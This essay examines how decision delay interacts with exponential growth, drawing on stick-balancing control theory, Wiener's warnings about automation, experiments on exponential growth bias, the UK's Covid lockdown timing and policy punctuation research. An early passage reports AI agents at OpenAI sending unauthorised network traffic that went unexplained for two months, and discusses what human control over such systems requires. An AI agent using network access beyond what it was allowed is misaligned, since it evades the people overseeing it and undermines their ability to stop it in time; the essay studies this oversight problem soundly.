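# Human Roles in Critical Decisions When Growth Is Fast and Society Is Complex

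## Decision loops, delay and doubling times

Researchers in control engineering, public health, political science, psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) study what people should do in critical decisions, where a mistake or delay causes large or irreversible harm. Examples are whether to close schools as an epidemic spreads, whether to halt trading as prices collapse, and whether to shut down a machine that has begun to do damage. The main question is whether people and their institutions can make these decisions in time. Those who doubt it disagree about whether to make people faster, slow the problem down, or hand the decision to a machine. Much of that disagreement depends on how fast the problem grows and how long a response takes.

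### The stages of a loop

A decision loop is the repeated cycle of observing a situation, judging it, deciding, acting and observing the result. When a person balances a broomstick upright on their palm, for example, their eyes detect a tilt, their brain works out which way the stick is falling and chooses a hand movement, their muscles carry it out, and their eyes detect whether the stick has come back. Each stage takes time, and latency is the total time from a change in the world to a response taking effect. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) uses 0.3 seconds as a typical value for a person, with visual processing as the largest part.

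In an institution, different people handle the stages, and any one stage can hold up the rest. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at the AI company OpenAI. Engineers there saw unauthorised network traffic from AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in May 2026, so observation more or less worked. But judgement took another two months, because nobody understood the traffic's wider significance until an audit in July.

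A loop is critical when a wrong or late decision causes large or irreversible harm, which dropping a broomstick does not. Irreversibility matters because a loop corrects its errors in later rounds. A thermostat that overheats a room at noon can cool it by one o'clock, but no later round can repair permanent damage.

### The roles a person can hold

Suppose a bank uses software to send its customers' transfers. If an employee must approve each transfer, that employee is in the loop. If the software holds each transfer for a few minutes before sending it, while an employee watches the list and can stop any item, the employee is on the loop. If the money leaves before anyone can step in, people are out of the loop. In all three cases, the bank's managers also set the software's goals and limits beforehand and review the results afterwards. Their work forms a slower loop around the fast one,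 with its own delay, so a manager who reviews results monthly can leave a bad rule running for a month.

Whether someone is on the loop or out of it depends on how much time they have, whatever their formal role. An employee who needs five minutes to understand a transfer but has only two is out of the loop, even with a stop button on the desk. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as requiring that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". For an irreversible action, that means before the point of no return. They also separate technical control from institutional control. A company has technical control if anyone can stop the system, but it may still lack institutional control, which requires particular people to have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop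 it.

A job title can also hide who does the judging. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on distinguishing a machine's prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A loan officer who signs whatever the software recommends still formally makes the decision, but the software now does the judging. A separate body of experiments examines how well people supervise machines when they do have the time.

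### How much a problem grows during a delay

Suppose a quantity doubles every d days and a response takes L days to have an effect. The delay contains L/d doublings, so when the response takes effect the quantity has grown by a factor of

2^(L/d)

A quantity that doubles every 3 days grows by a factor of 2^(7/3), or about 5, during a 7-day delay. A legislature could take 36 months to pass a law and bring it into force. In that time, a quantity that doubles every 4 months would double nine times, growing by a factor of 512.

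| Doubling time | Delay | Growth when the response takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 7 days | about 5-fold |
| 3 days | 9 days | 8-fold |
| 3 days | 16 days | about 40-fold |
| 4 months | 18 months | about 23-fold |
| 4 months | 36 months | 512-fold |
| 12 months | 36 months | 8-fold |

When one delay follows another, their growth factors multiply. If a quantity doubles every three days, it grows about 5-fold during a 7-day delay and 8-fold during a further 9-day delay, or about 40-fold over the full 16 days. Halving a delay therefore reduces the growth factor to its square root. With a doubling time of four months, cutting a delay from 36 months to 18 reduces growth from 512-fold to about 23-fold. The result is also very sensitive to the doubling time. Over 36 months, someone who assumes a doubling time of four months when the true figure is twelve will expect 512-fold growth and see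 8-fold.

The formula also gives a deadline for the response. If harm becomes irreversible once the quantity reaches F times its present size, the response must take effect within d × log₂F. When F is 10, that is about 3.3 doubling times, or ten days in the fast case and a little over thirteen months in the slow one.

*Challenges in control of Covid-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2020) estimated from European data that, in the first wave, cases doubled about every three days before governments restricted contact, and that the effect of restrictions typically showed only nine days, or three doublings, after they began. In the UK, the government advised people with symptoms to isolate on 13 March 2020, and over the following nine days daily confirmed cases rose roughly eightfold before growth slowed. The delay arose because infected people took days to develop symptoms and more days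 to become ill enough for hospital. The UK was then testing only those who got that far, so each day's count reflected infections from more than a week earlier. Any time the government spent deliberating added to the delay. The nine-day figure is an estimate, since some people had probably begun to keep their distance without being told to, but the pattern in Italy was similar.

Pellis and colleagues drew two practical conclusions. The first is that the doubling time and the delay indicate how soon measures must start, and analysts can estimate both without an elaborate model. Epidemiologists usually plan around the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects, but it indicates only how strong the measures must be. The second is that when cases double every three days, the immense effort of doubling a hospital's beds gives it only three more days before they fill.

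Leong and Doyle prove that there is a limit to how far even a clever decision-maker can make up for delay when balancing a broomstick. In their simplified model, a tilting stick moves away from the vertical exponentially, at a rate p that for a light stick is close to √(g/l), where g is the acceleration of gravity and l is two-thirds of the stick's length. With a total delay of τ, the loop in the worst case magnifies errors in what the eye perceives at least e^(τp) times. Anything that grows at rate p doubles every (ln 2)/p, so e^(τp) equals 2^(L/d), where L is the delay and d is the doubling time. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the minimum is about 2.6 for a stick 1.5 metres long and about 6.5 for one a quarter as long, which is why a ruler is harder to balance than a broom.

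The bound holds for any controller, however skilled. A shorter delay or slower growth lowers it, and poor observation raises it. A person who watches a point too low on the stick faces a higher bound at the same delay, because part of the motion becomes hard to see. Leong and Doyle call their model grossly oversimplified even for a stick, and applying it to a government is only an analogy. The analogy still gives a reason to doubt that better judgement alone can make up for a delay of many doubling times.

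A large growth factor such as 512 describes only the quantity that doubles. If a computer's calculations per second grow 512-fold, harm might hardly change, or might change only past some threshold. Harm can also grow faster than the measured quantity. In Italy in early 2020, deaths rose faster than confirmed cases, and Pellis and colleagues listed overfull hospitals and outbreaks in care homes among the possible reasons. An argument that fast doubling is dangerous therefore also needs a premise about how harm depends on the measured quantity, and the evidence for that premise is often much weaker than the evidence for the growth.

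Real growth often levels off. An epidemic runs short of people to infect, and a new product runs short of buyers. In the logistic curve, the simplest model of this, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. The rate is nine-tenths of its original value when the quantity is at a tenth of its ceiling, and half when the quantity is at half its ceiling. A quantity that starts at a hundredth of its ceiling cannot grow 512-fold. The early part of a logistic curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so people who must decide early can seldom tell from the data where the ceiling is.

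### What "keeping pace" can mean

When people argue about whether institutions keep pace with fast change, they may mean any of three things. The most urgent is deciding before harm becomes irreversible, which is a deadline, and the formula applies to it directly. A more demanding standard is deciding with the same care and understanding as in the past, even though there are more decisions and each concerns something more complicated. A regulator who stops reading the files in order to approve every product on time meets the deadline but fails this standard.

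The remaining meaning is changing the rules as often as the technology changes. The claim that laws and institutions cannot do this is called the pacing problem. Amendments are easy to count, but the count alone is not very informative. A law that requires drivers to take due care needs no revision when a carmaker brings out a new model. A legislature could also rewrite a technical standard every year and still act after the damage each time.

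The same distinction matters when Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI laboratories publish two durations for each new system: the time to build it and the time an independent team needs to check it. They warn against treating the comparison as a threshold, because an adequate review need not be quicker than the work it reviews. They care more about what they call review debt, which builds up when a laboratory takes its next step while serious questions about the last one remain open. Avoiding this debt requires good reviews that finish before the next step, so a laboratory with slow reviewers could still avoid it by waiting for them.

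### Wiener's argument and Samuel's reply

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the belief that people can always intervene in a machine they have made. He granted that people may be able, in principle, to understand any machine they build, but understanding takes time, and a fast machine may finish its task before their criticism can make a difference. Similarly, a car may hit a wall before its driver can react to what he sees and brake. Wiener also did not think that designers could foresee everything, and he cited checkers programs at IBM that were already beating the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play and training.

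Wiener also described human action as "a feedback action", which means that the power to stop a machine is useless without the information that shows when to stop it. He compared the situation to ataxia, a condition in which a patient may have sound muscles but cannot stand, because the brain receives no reliable information about the body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory set to maximise production, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. This can happen even if the factory is slow and the stock grows at a steady rate without doubling, because the owner's information arrives too late. Wiener concluded that people who start a process they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. He added that the trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time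 scales, whichever is faster.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which he denied that a machine is a genie or has a will. He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, only what people put into a machine comes out of it, and that any "intentions" it seems to have are the programmer's or are derived from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer set.

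Samuel's account is a serious objection to the idea of a machine with purposes of its own, and it keeps responsibility with people, but it does not answer the argument from delay. Wiener's car and bottle factory have no will either, and the factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what he specified. If anything, Samuel's account makes Wiener's conclusion more pressing, because a machine that follows instructions fixed in advance will follow mistaken ones until somebody notices.

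Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he had not changed his mind two decades later. In draft comments sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and said computers had contributed greatly to human progress, even though he considered them a million times faster than the brain. Two decades of benefit are real evidence against a general dread of automation, but weaker evidence about Wiener's narrower claim, which concerns actions too fast and too final to interrupt. Samuel observed that computers had so far served mainly to store and process information. Much work of that kind leaves a person time to read the output before acting on it.

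Unlike Wiener's driver, who knows what to do but acts too late, many decision-makers must first work out what to do. The standard account of how they do this is bounded rationality, which the American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon developed in the 1950s. Economists had commonly modelled people as knowing every option, foreseeing the consequences and calculating the best choice. Simon instead assumed that people have limited information, attention, computing power and time, so they search only until they find an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. This is not irrational, because searching further takes more time and attention. But when a problem doubles quickly, the search must be short, and a decision-maker may have to accept a worse option to meet the deadline, even if they correctly judge how fast the problem is growing.

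## How people misjudge exponential growth, and what a week's delay cost in 2020

Many people underestimate exponential growth. If a town has 100 cases of a disease on Monday and 200 on Thursday, someone who assumes linear growth will expect 300 by Sunday. If cases are doubling every three days, there will be 400. The error is modest at first but grows quickly. Fifteen days after the first Monday, linear growth gives 600 cases and doubling gives 3,200. After thirty days, the figures are 1,100 and 102,400.

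Psychologists and economists call this error exponential growth bias. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman defined it in 2009 as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". They were writing about compound interest in household finance, but *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (Berg, Lungu and colleagues, 2022) uses their definition in a review of research on epidemics. If someone borrows £1,000 at 20% a year and repays nothing, the debt reaches about £6,200 after ten years, but a borrower who counts £200 of interest a year expects to owe £3,000. The same mistake makes saving look less worthwhile than it is. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021) cites several studies that link the bias to decisions about debt, retirement savings and household spending.

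Research on this bias goes back to *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), by the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria. Later researchers found the bias hard to remove. According to a summary in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020), people make the error both with abstract series of numbers and with examples that are easier to picture, such as duckweed spreading over a pond. They make it even when they are paid for correct answers, or have mathematical training or experience with growth. Wagenaar and H. Timmers reported in 1978 that people extrapolate no better when they see more data points. Another week of figures may therefore not make a danger obvious.

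People are also too confident in these forecasts. Lammers and colleagues cite work by the economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff, among others, which found that overconfidence is especially strong in people who know least about exponential growth and consistently assume that growth is linear. Someone who knew they were bad at such forecasts could use a calculator or ask an expert, but an overconfident person sees no need to. Jäckle and Ettensperger add that when people do notice a difficulty, they tend to blame their mental arithmetic, though the real problem is that they misunderstand how the quantity grows.

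### Experiments during the pandemic

Lammers and colleagues ran three online experiments with American participants in the second half of March 2020, when confirmed cases in the United States were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants guessed the total number of cases on each day from 17 to 21 March. Their average guesses rose in almost a straight line. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did. They also overestimated the early numbers by more, so their error did not come from thinking the virus was rare.

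This experiment partly tested memory, because newspapers had already printed the right answers. Someone who only vaguely remembered the week's news might give similar numbers for every day, which would also make the line too flat.

The second experiment tested whether a warning could reduce the error. A randomly chosen group first read, in three sentences, that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses then curved upwards more than the control group's, though the warning removed only part of the error. They also supported social distancing more strongly (p = 0.019, meaning that if the warning had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time).

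In the third experiment, which required no recall, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number fifteen days later. Some estimated only the final number, while others first estimated the numbers for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. The final estimates of those who worked in steps were on average 2.7 times as high, and these participants were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024). Because both groups had the same information, these differences came from working in steps.

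Jäckle and Ettensperger repeated this third experiment with 124 students on introductory politics courses in Germany in late November 2020. They told the students that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, and asked them to estimate the number on 9 April. Doubling every three days, it would reach 1.6 million. Students who received a hint to double the number every three days, with space to write down the intermediate numbers, gave estimates 142% higher on average than students who did not. The bias was about as strong as in the American sample, although Jäckle and Ettensperger had expected it to be weaker because most of the students had recently studied mathematics at school and had heard about exponential growth in the news for months.

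The replication gives weaker evidence that correcting the bias changes political opinions. Jäckle and Ettensperger asked about four measures, and the hint clearly raised approval of only one, limits on social contact (p = 0.037). It had little or no effect on approval of closing restaurants, compulsory masks or part-time teaching in schools. Even if the hint had no effect at all, four independent tests would produce at least one result this strong about 14% of the time. However, the sample was small, so the study could easily have missed modest effects on the other three measures. They also re-examined the American data and concluded that 10–15% of the respondents had probably not read the questions properly or had clicked at random, which pushed up the average estimates. Neither team measured whether people then stayed at home.

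### Extending the curve too far

The opposite error is to assume that fast growth will continue after it has begun to slow. The students' answer of 1.6 million, for example, is right only if cases keep doubling every three days for the whole period.

England in spring 2020 shows how large this error can be. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) divides the first wave into periods with different growth rates. Confirmed cases first rose by about 21% a day, doubling every 3.6 days. Between 20 and 23 March the rate fell to about 6% a day, and in early April cases began to fall by about 4% a day. An analyst who extended the first rate for two weeks from 21 March would have predicted 14 times as many daily cases. At the new rate they grew only 2.3-fold, so the forecast would have been more than six times too high.

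To avoid both errors, a forecaster has to ask what could slow the growth, such as a shortage of people to infect or a fall in contact between them. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimated that even by December 2020 the virus had infected only between about 8% and 22% of the population in each English region. In March, then, there were still plenty of people left to infect, and only a change in behaviour could have slowed the virus much. Such changes also make forecasts hard to judge afterwards. If an alarming forecast persuades people to stay at home, the predicted cases never appear, and the forecaster may seem to have misread the curve.

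### The UK's delay, stage by stage

Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). The UK government is responsible for public health in England, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own governments. The inquiry's evidence is enough to divide the delay roughly into the stages of a decision loop.

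The first stage, seeing the problem, went badly because the country had little testing and weak surveillance. England recorded its first death on 5 March. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it became clear only by 13 March that the true number of cases was several times higher than previously estimated, and that the plan to slow the virus without stopping it could overwhelm hospitals. An undercount like this has much the same effect as a delay. If the true number is four times the estimate, the epidemic is two doublings further on than officials believe, which is about a week at England's early growth rate.

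Poor testing does not explain everything, though, because officials had reasons to worry before they had good data. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reported that all four UK governments knew that, in a reasonable worst case, the virus would infect up to 80% of the population and kill very many people. Yet Hallett called February a "lost month". The health department gave misleading assurances, and many believed the UK was well prepared.

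Exponential growth bias may have contributed to this misjudgement, but the inquiry's main findings concern missing information, false reassurance and a lack of urgency. Arnold and colleagues suggest that public and political figures may not appreciate how exponentials behave, and that "wait and see", which works for many routine problems, is dangerous in a pandemic. But the experiments on the bias tested members of the public and students, while ministers had epidemiologists to do the calculations. A minister can accept a projection and still do too little because he trusts the country's preparations or fears the damage from a lockdown.

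The scale of the problem became clear on 13 March, but the UK government did not order a lockdown until 23 March. On 16 March, it advised people to keep their distance, isolate when ill and quarantine with their households. At the early growth rate, daily cases would have increased by a factor of 6.7 over those ten days. If the advice immediately slowed growth to 6% a day, they increased by a factor of about 2.7 instead. The advice reduced the harm from each further day of deliberation, though it did not stop the epidemic.

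Once the government acted, people cut their contacts quickly, but the effect took longer to appear in the figures. Arnold and colleagues found that the growth of confirmed cases changed again between 3 and 7 April, at least ten days after the first full day of lockdown. Ministers could do little about the part of this lag caused by illness and testing, but they had much more control over how long they took to judge the situation and decide.

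### The model behind the 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that a lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England up to 1 July 2020. People were already arguing about the delay in June 2020, when John Edmunds, a scientific adviser to the government, said it had probably "cost a lot of lives", while the health secretary, Matt Hancock, insisted that the government had taken the right decisions at the right time.

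The figure comes from a model by Knock and colleagues, a team that included Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London, who gave evidence to the inquiry. They modelled each of England's seven health service regions, dividing the population by age and stage of infection and treating care homes and hospitals separately. They then found the parameters that best reproduced the recorded deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, virus tests and antibody surveys, which gave them an estimate of how easily the virus spread at each point in the year. To estimate the effect of delay, they changed the date of the lockdown and ran the model again.

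A lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in the first wave from 48,600 to an estimated 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400). A lockdown one week later would have raised them to an estimated 132,800. The timing of the lockdown's end mattered much less. Knock and colleagues estimated that ending it two weeks early would have added about 9,400 deaths by December, and that ending it two weeks late would have prevented about 8,300. A week mattered more at the start because infections were growing fastest then, and each one prevented would have led to many more.

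Arnold and colleagues used a much simpler method. They measured how the growth rate of confirmed cases changed, moved those changes a week earlier, and assumed that the same proportion of confirmed cases would die.

| Estimate for England | Deaths in the model with actual timing | Deaths with measures a week earlier | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues, all deaths to 1 July | 48,600 | 25,600 (15,900 to 38,400) | 47% |
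| Arnold and colleagues, hospital deaths to 1 June | 28,000 | 7,200 (5,400 to 8,900) | 74% |
| Arnold and colleagues, all deaths to 1 June | 46,400 | 12,000 (8,900 to 14,800) | 74% |

The 74% follows almost directly from the growth formula, so it is not strong independent evidence that the week mattered. Removing seven days of growth at 21% a day divides cases by 3.8, a reduction of 74%. The more detailed model gives a smaller effect, and care homes may explain part of the difference. They accounted for an estimated 28% of deaths, and Knock and colleagues found that infections there kept rising after the lockdown had begun to reduce them elsewhere. Partly for this reason, Arnold and colleagues consider their estimate for hospital deaths more reliable than their estimate for all deaths.

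The inquiry also described the 23,000 figure inaccurately. In a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Ed Humpherson, director general of the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected to the inquiry's executive summary saying that modelling had "established" the reduction. He also pointed out, after checking with Ferguson, that the model had moved both the lockdown and the advice of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate for advice on 9 March and a lockdown on 16 March, but the executive summary described only a lockdown on or just after 16 March. Without the extra week of advice, the same model would presumably show a smaller reduction, though nobody has published that figure in this exchange.

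In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definite and noted that the main report says an earlier lockdown "could have" led to the reduction. He also said the published paper had not made the earlier advice clear. He stood by the conclusion on timing, which he said rested on all the evidence the inquiry had heard, not on one model.

### Were people already slowing the spread?

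A deeper objection is that both models attribute the slowdown largely to official measures. Many people may have started to avoid others because they saw the news from Italy or knew someone who was ill, whatever the government did. Knock and colleagues let the rate of transmission change course at the dates of important policy changes, and Arnold and colleagues state that they assumed the policies caused the changes in growth. Moving the measures a week earlier in either model therefore moves the public's caution a week earlier too. But people would have seen fewer deaths by then and might have been less frightened, so the models may overstate what an earlier order would have achieved.

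There is good evidence that growth slowed before the lockdown could have affected confirmed cases. It fell from 21% to 6% a day, a larger change than the one that followed the lockdown. The lockdown may still have been necessary, because at 6% a day cases double every twelve days. People might have become more careful as deaths mounted, and cases might have fallen without an order, but nobody can observe what would have happened because the government issued one.

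An earlier lockdown should also help less when people are already reducing their contacts. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a study of the epidemic on the island of Ireland, found that starting lockdowns one or two weeks earlier would have substantially reduced hospital admissions in most cases. Starting the second lockdown one week earlier would have had no clear effect in either Northern Ireland or the Republic. People in both places had already been reducing their contacts before it began.

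Other critics doubt that lockdowns saved many lives. According to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the inquiry of treating a speculative model as established history. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) cited a meta-analysis of many studies, which estimated that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. It also cited a comparison in which countries whose governments acted earlier did not have fewer excess deaths.

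These comparisons avoid the models' assumptions but have other problems. The average effect of lockdowns across many places can be small even if an early lockdown during rapid growth saves many lives, because the average includes lockdowns that began after people had changed their behaviour. Governments facing the worst outbreaks may also have acted soonest, which would make early action look less effective than it was. The critics have a stronger case about the harm lockdowns do to education, livelihoods and other medical care, which a count of COVID-19 deaths in the first wave leaves out. That count also leaves out later waves, and Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government also brought forward its autumn measures.

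An earlier lockdown might also have been shorter. Arnold and colleagues estimated that if the measures had begun a week earlier, it would have taken 35 days of lockdown, instead of 69, to bring daily cases down to their 1 June level. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry similarly found that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. If so, ministers who hesitated to protect people's freedom and livelihoods may have restricted both for longer.

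The evidence that acting earlier would have saved lives is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how many. Cases were growing quickly and few people were immune, so almost any measure that reduced contact would have prevented more infections if it had started sooner. The estimate of 23,000 deaths avoided depends on assumptions about behaviour that cannot be settled from the data, and the actual number could have been well above or below that.

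### Governments that acted sooner

Several European governments acted before the UK. Arnold and colleagues date Italy's lockdown to 9 March and Ireland's to 12 March, eleven days before the UK's. The Irish government did not necessarily have a shorter decision loop, because a government can act earlier and still be late relative to its own epidemic. The UK's four governments offer a closer comparison in the second wave, since by then they had all been through the same first wave and had far more information.

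The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that in autumn 2020 Scotland quickly introduced strict measures in places with outbreaks. Cases in Scotland grew more gradually, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" did not start until 23 October. The inquiry concluded that a short lockdown in England in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the national lockdown that began there on 5 November.

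Local measures probably contributed more to Scotland's speed than having a small group of ministers in charge. Ministers who can restrict one town do not have to wait until the danger justifies closing a whole country, so they can respond to weaker evidence and reverse a mistake with less disruption. Scotland's small group may also have decided faster than the Welsh cabinet, which worked mostly by consensus, but the UK government often bypassed its cabinet too and was still slow. The effect of local measures is an inference from a few cases, and differences in how widely the virus was already spreading may also have helped Scotland.

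The autumn delays are harder to excuse than the spring ones. In March, ministers lacked tests and had never ordered a lockdown. By October they had experience of both the virus and lockdowns, yet the Welsh government still took 18 days to act on advice. At the growth rate of early March, cases would have grown about 30-fold in that time. The autumn wave grew more slowly, which gave ministers more time to decide but also made waiting easier to justify.

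## Why governments ignore most signals and overreact to a few

Government departments can handle thousands of routine matters at the same time, because one office can pay pensions while another inspects bridges. But a major policy change usually needs the cabinet or the legislature, which can deal with only a few matters at once. If a banking crisis fills the cabinet's week, a growing housing shortage has to wait, even if officials have already written an accurate report on it.

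The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built a theory of policy change on this bottleneck, extending bounded rationality from people to institutions. In their theory, called punctuated equilibrium, a policy stays almost the same for years, then changes abruptly once the issue gets enough attention and support.

*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) uses US Social Security, the federal pension system, as an example. After major amendments in 1939, presidents Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman urged further reform, advisory commissions agreed, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Expansion would also have raised money during the war, because new members would have paid contributions for years before drawing pensions. Yet until 1950 Congress made only two minor changes, one for some seamen and one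 for survivors of veterans killed in the war.

In August 1950, Truman signed a law that raised Social Security benefits by 77% and covered far more people. Inflation-adjusted spending had grown by 3% in the previous fiscal year. It grew by 25% and then 37% over the next two, or 71% in total. Congress had known about the problem for a decade, so the delay came mostly from the difficulty of agreeing on what to do.

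### Four costs of changing a policy

Jones and colleagues list four costs of turning new information into a change of policy. Suppose lead is getting into a town's water. A cognitive cost arises if the council is too busy with other matters to realise it has a decision to make. Once it suspects a problem, testing the pipes is an information cost. Persuading a majority to pay for new pipes is a decision cost, as is any hurdle the rules impose, such as a second vote. Making sure the contractor does the agreed work is a transaction cost.

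Together, these costs create institutional friction. Jones and colleagues argue that in a democracy, reaching agreement usually costs much more than the formalities that follow, so they count decision and transaction costs together. These costs rise as a proposal advances. A committee chair can arrange a hearing fairly easily, but a new US law normally needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president.

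Friction can also make the eventual response larger. Jones and Baumgartner suggest in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* that opponents can often block a modest reform, but their resistance weakens under strong pressure. Some may join the campaign and demand more than the original problem required. Policy therefore barely changes until a signal is strong, and then it changes disproportionately.

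### Looking for friction in the pattern of change

Researchers cannot measure every signal a government receives, so Jones and colleagues studied the sizes of its responses. They relied on the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent influences roughly follows a bell-shaped normal distribution if none dominates, even if the separate influences do not. A government that responded in proportion to thousands of unrelated problems should therefore make many small changes, some moderate ones and very few large ones. Compared with this pattern, friction should produce more tiny and very large changes and fewer moderate ones.

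Kurtosis measures this difference. For n changes x₁ to xₙ with mean μ, it is

k = [Σ(xᵢ − μ)⁴ / n] / [Σ(xᵢ − μ)² / n]²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 98 out of 100 budgets stay the same, one rises by 50% and one falls by 50%, the kurtosis of the changes is 125,000 / 50², or 50. The two large changes produce this high value because kurtosis raises each deviation from the mean to the fourth power.

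Jones and colleagues assembled 15 data sets with 305,486 observations. They sorted news stories, hearings, executive orders and laws by topic, then measured how each topic's share changed from year to year. For elections they measured swings in the vote, and for budgets the percentage change in spending, adjusted for inflation. The table lists their results by how hard they expected it to be to act in each setting, from easiest to hardest. Stock trading comes first because a buyer needs nobody else's approval to respond to news.

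| Series | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Dow Jones share index, daily changes | 7.63 |
| Presidential elections | 5.85 |
| Senate elections | 4.52 |
| House elections | 3.67 |
| *New York Times* stories | 10.18 |
| Senate hearings | 28.42 |
| House hearings | 29.28 |
| *Congressional Quarterly* stories | 23.54 |
| Executive orders | 9.75 |
| Laws | 23.81 |
| Total federal spending | 59.55 |
| Budget authority, by programme | 85.29 |

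Every value is above 3. The average is 6.37 for markets, elections and general news, about 23 for the series from hearings to laws, and 72.42 for budgets. Within these groups, the order is often wrong. Laws score lower than hearings, executive orders score much lower than expected, and the three kinds of election are in reverse order.

Because a few extreme values can dominate kurtosis, Jones and colleagues left out changes above 1,000%. They also used a second method, which measured how quickly cases became rarer as the changes grew larger. For increases, this method put news, hearings, *Congressional Quarterly* stories, executive orders and laws in the predicted order, and did the same for the elections. The evidence that friction rises steadily therefore depends partly on the method, but budgets stand out under both.

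Counting laws is also a crude way to measure policy. The 1950 Social Security law counts once, the same as a minor amendment, and its real size appears only in the budget data.

### The same test in Belgium and Denmark

The framers of the US Constitution deliberately made change difficult, so the pattern might have been specific to the United States. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compared the United States with Belgium and Denmark, using 32 data series. Denmark has a single-chamber parliament and strong parties, which should make it easier to turn voters' demands into policy. Comparing institutions within each country is also useful because they all face the same recessions, droughts and wars, so differences between them should come from how they work.

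Baumgartner and colleagues preferred L-kurtosis, a related measure that single extreme values affect less. A normal distribution scores about 0.123. Their published values give these averages:

| Country | Elections, news and protests | Parliament and government | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Denmark | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Belgium | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

The first Danish figure covers elections only, because the printed value for radio news, 0.025, contradicts the statement that every series was above normal.

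Baumgartner and colleagues concluded that friction rises at each stage, but only the step to budgets is large. Measured by L-kurtosis, American lawmaking and hearings are no more punctuated on average than elections and news. Ordinary kurtosis does show a rise between those two stages in the United States and Denmark, but not in Belgium. Some of the jump at budgets may come from differences in what is measured. A budget starts from last year's amount, whereas the count of parliamentary questions starts each year at zero, so budgets would probably show more tiny changes even if agreement were equally easy.

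Executive orders fit the theory better. An American president can issue one with a single signature, and their L-kurtosis is 0.25. In Belgium, where the whole cabinet has to adopt them, it is 0.32. This is only one comparison, but friction would produce such a difference. The three countries' budgets are similar, however, which suggests that a simpler constitution does not remove the pattern. Baumgartner and colleagues think limited human attention may explain this, since it constrains every government.

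### Other explanations for the same pattern

Jones and Baumgartner argued that a government that weighed many sources of information sensibly would average out their extremes, so extreme events could not explain why governments ignore most signals and overreact to a few. In a simulation, they summed five variables that were not normally distributed. With equal weights, the total had a kurtosis of 2.94, almost exactly the 3 of a normal distribution. When one variable received 80% of the weight, as when officials fix on a single indicator, kurtosis rose to 5.65.

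Their conclusion is too strong. The central limit theorem works well only if the influences are mostly independent and none is large enough to dominate. A war or a pandemic affects defence, health, trade and employment together, so even a government that responded in proportion would make several very large changes at once.

Combining different budgets can also create the pattern. Suppose changes in every programme follow a normal distribution with the same mean, but the standard deviation is 50% for one programme in ten and 3% for the rest. The combined data then have a kurtosis of about 28, even without friction.

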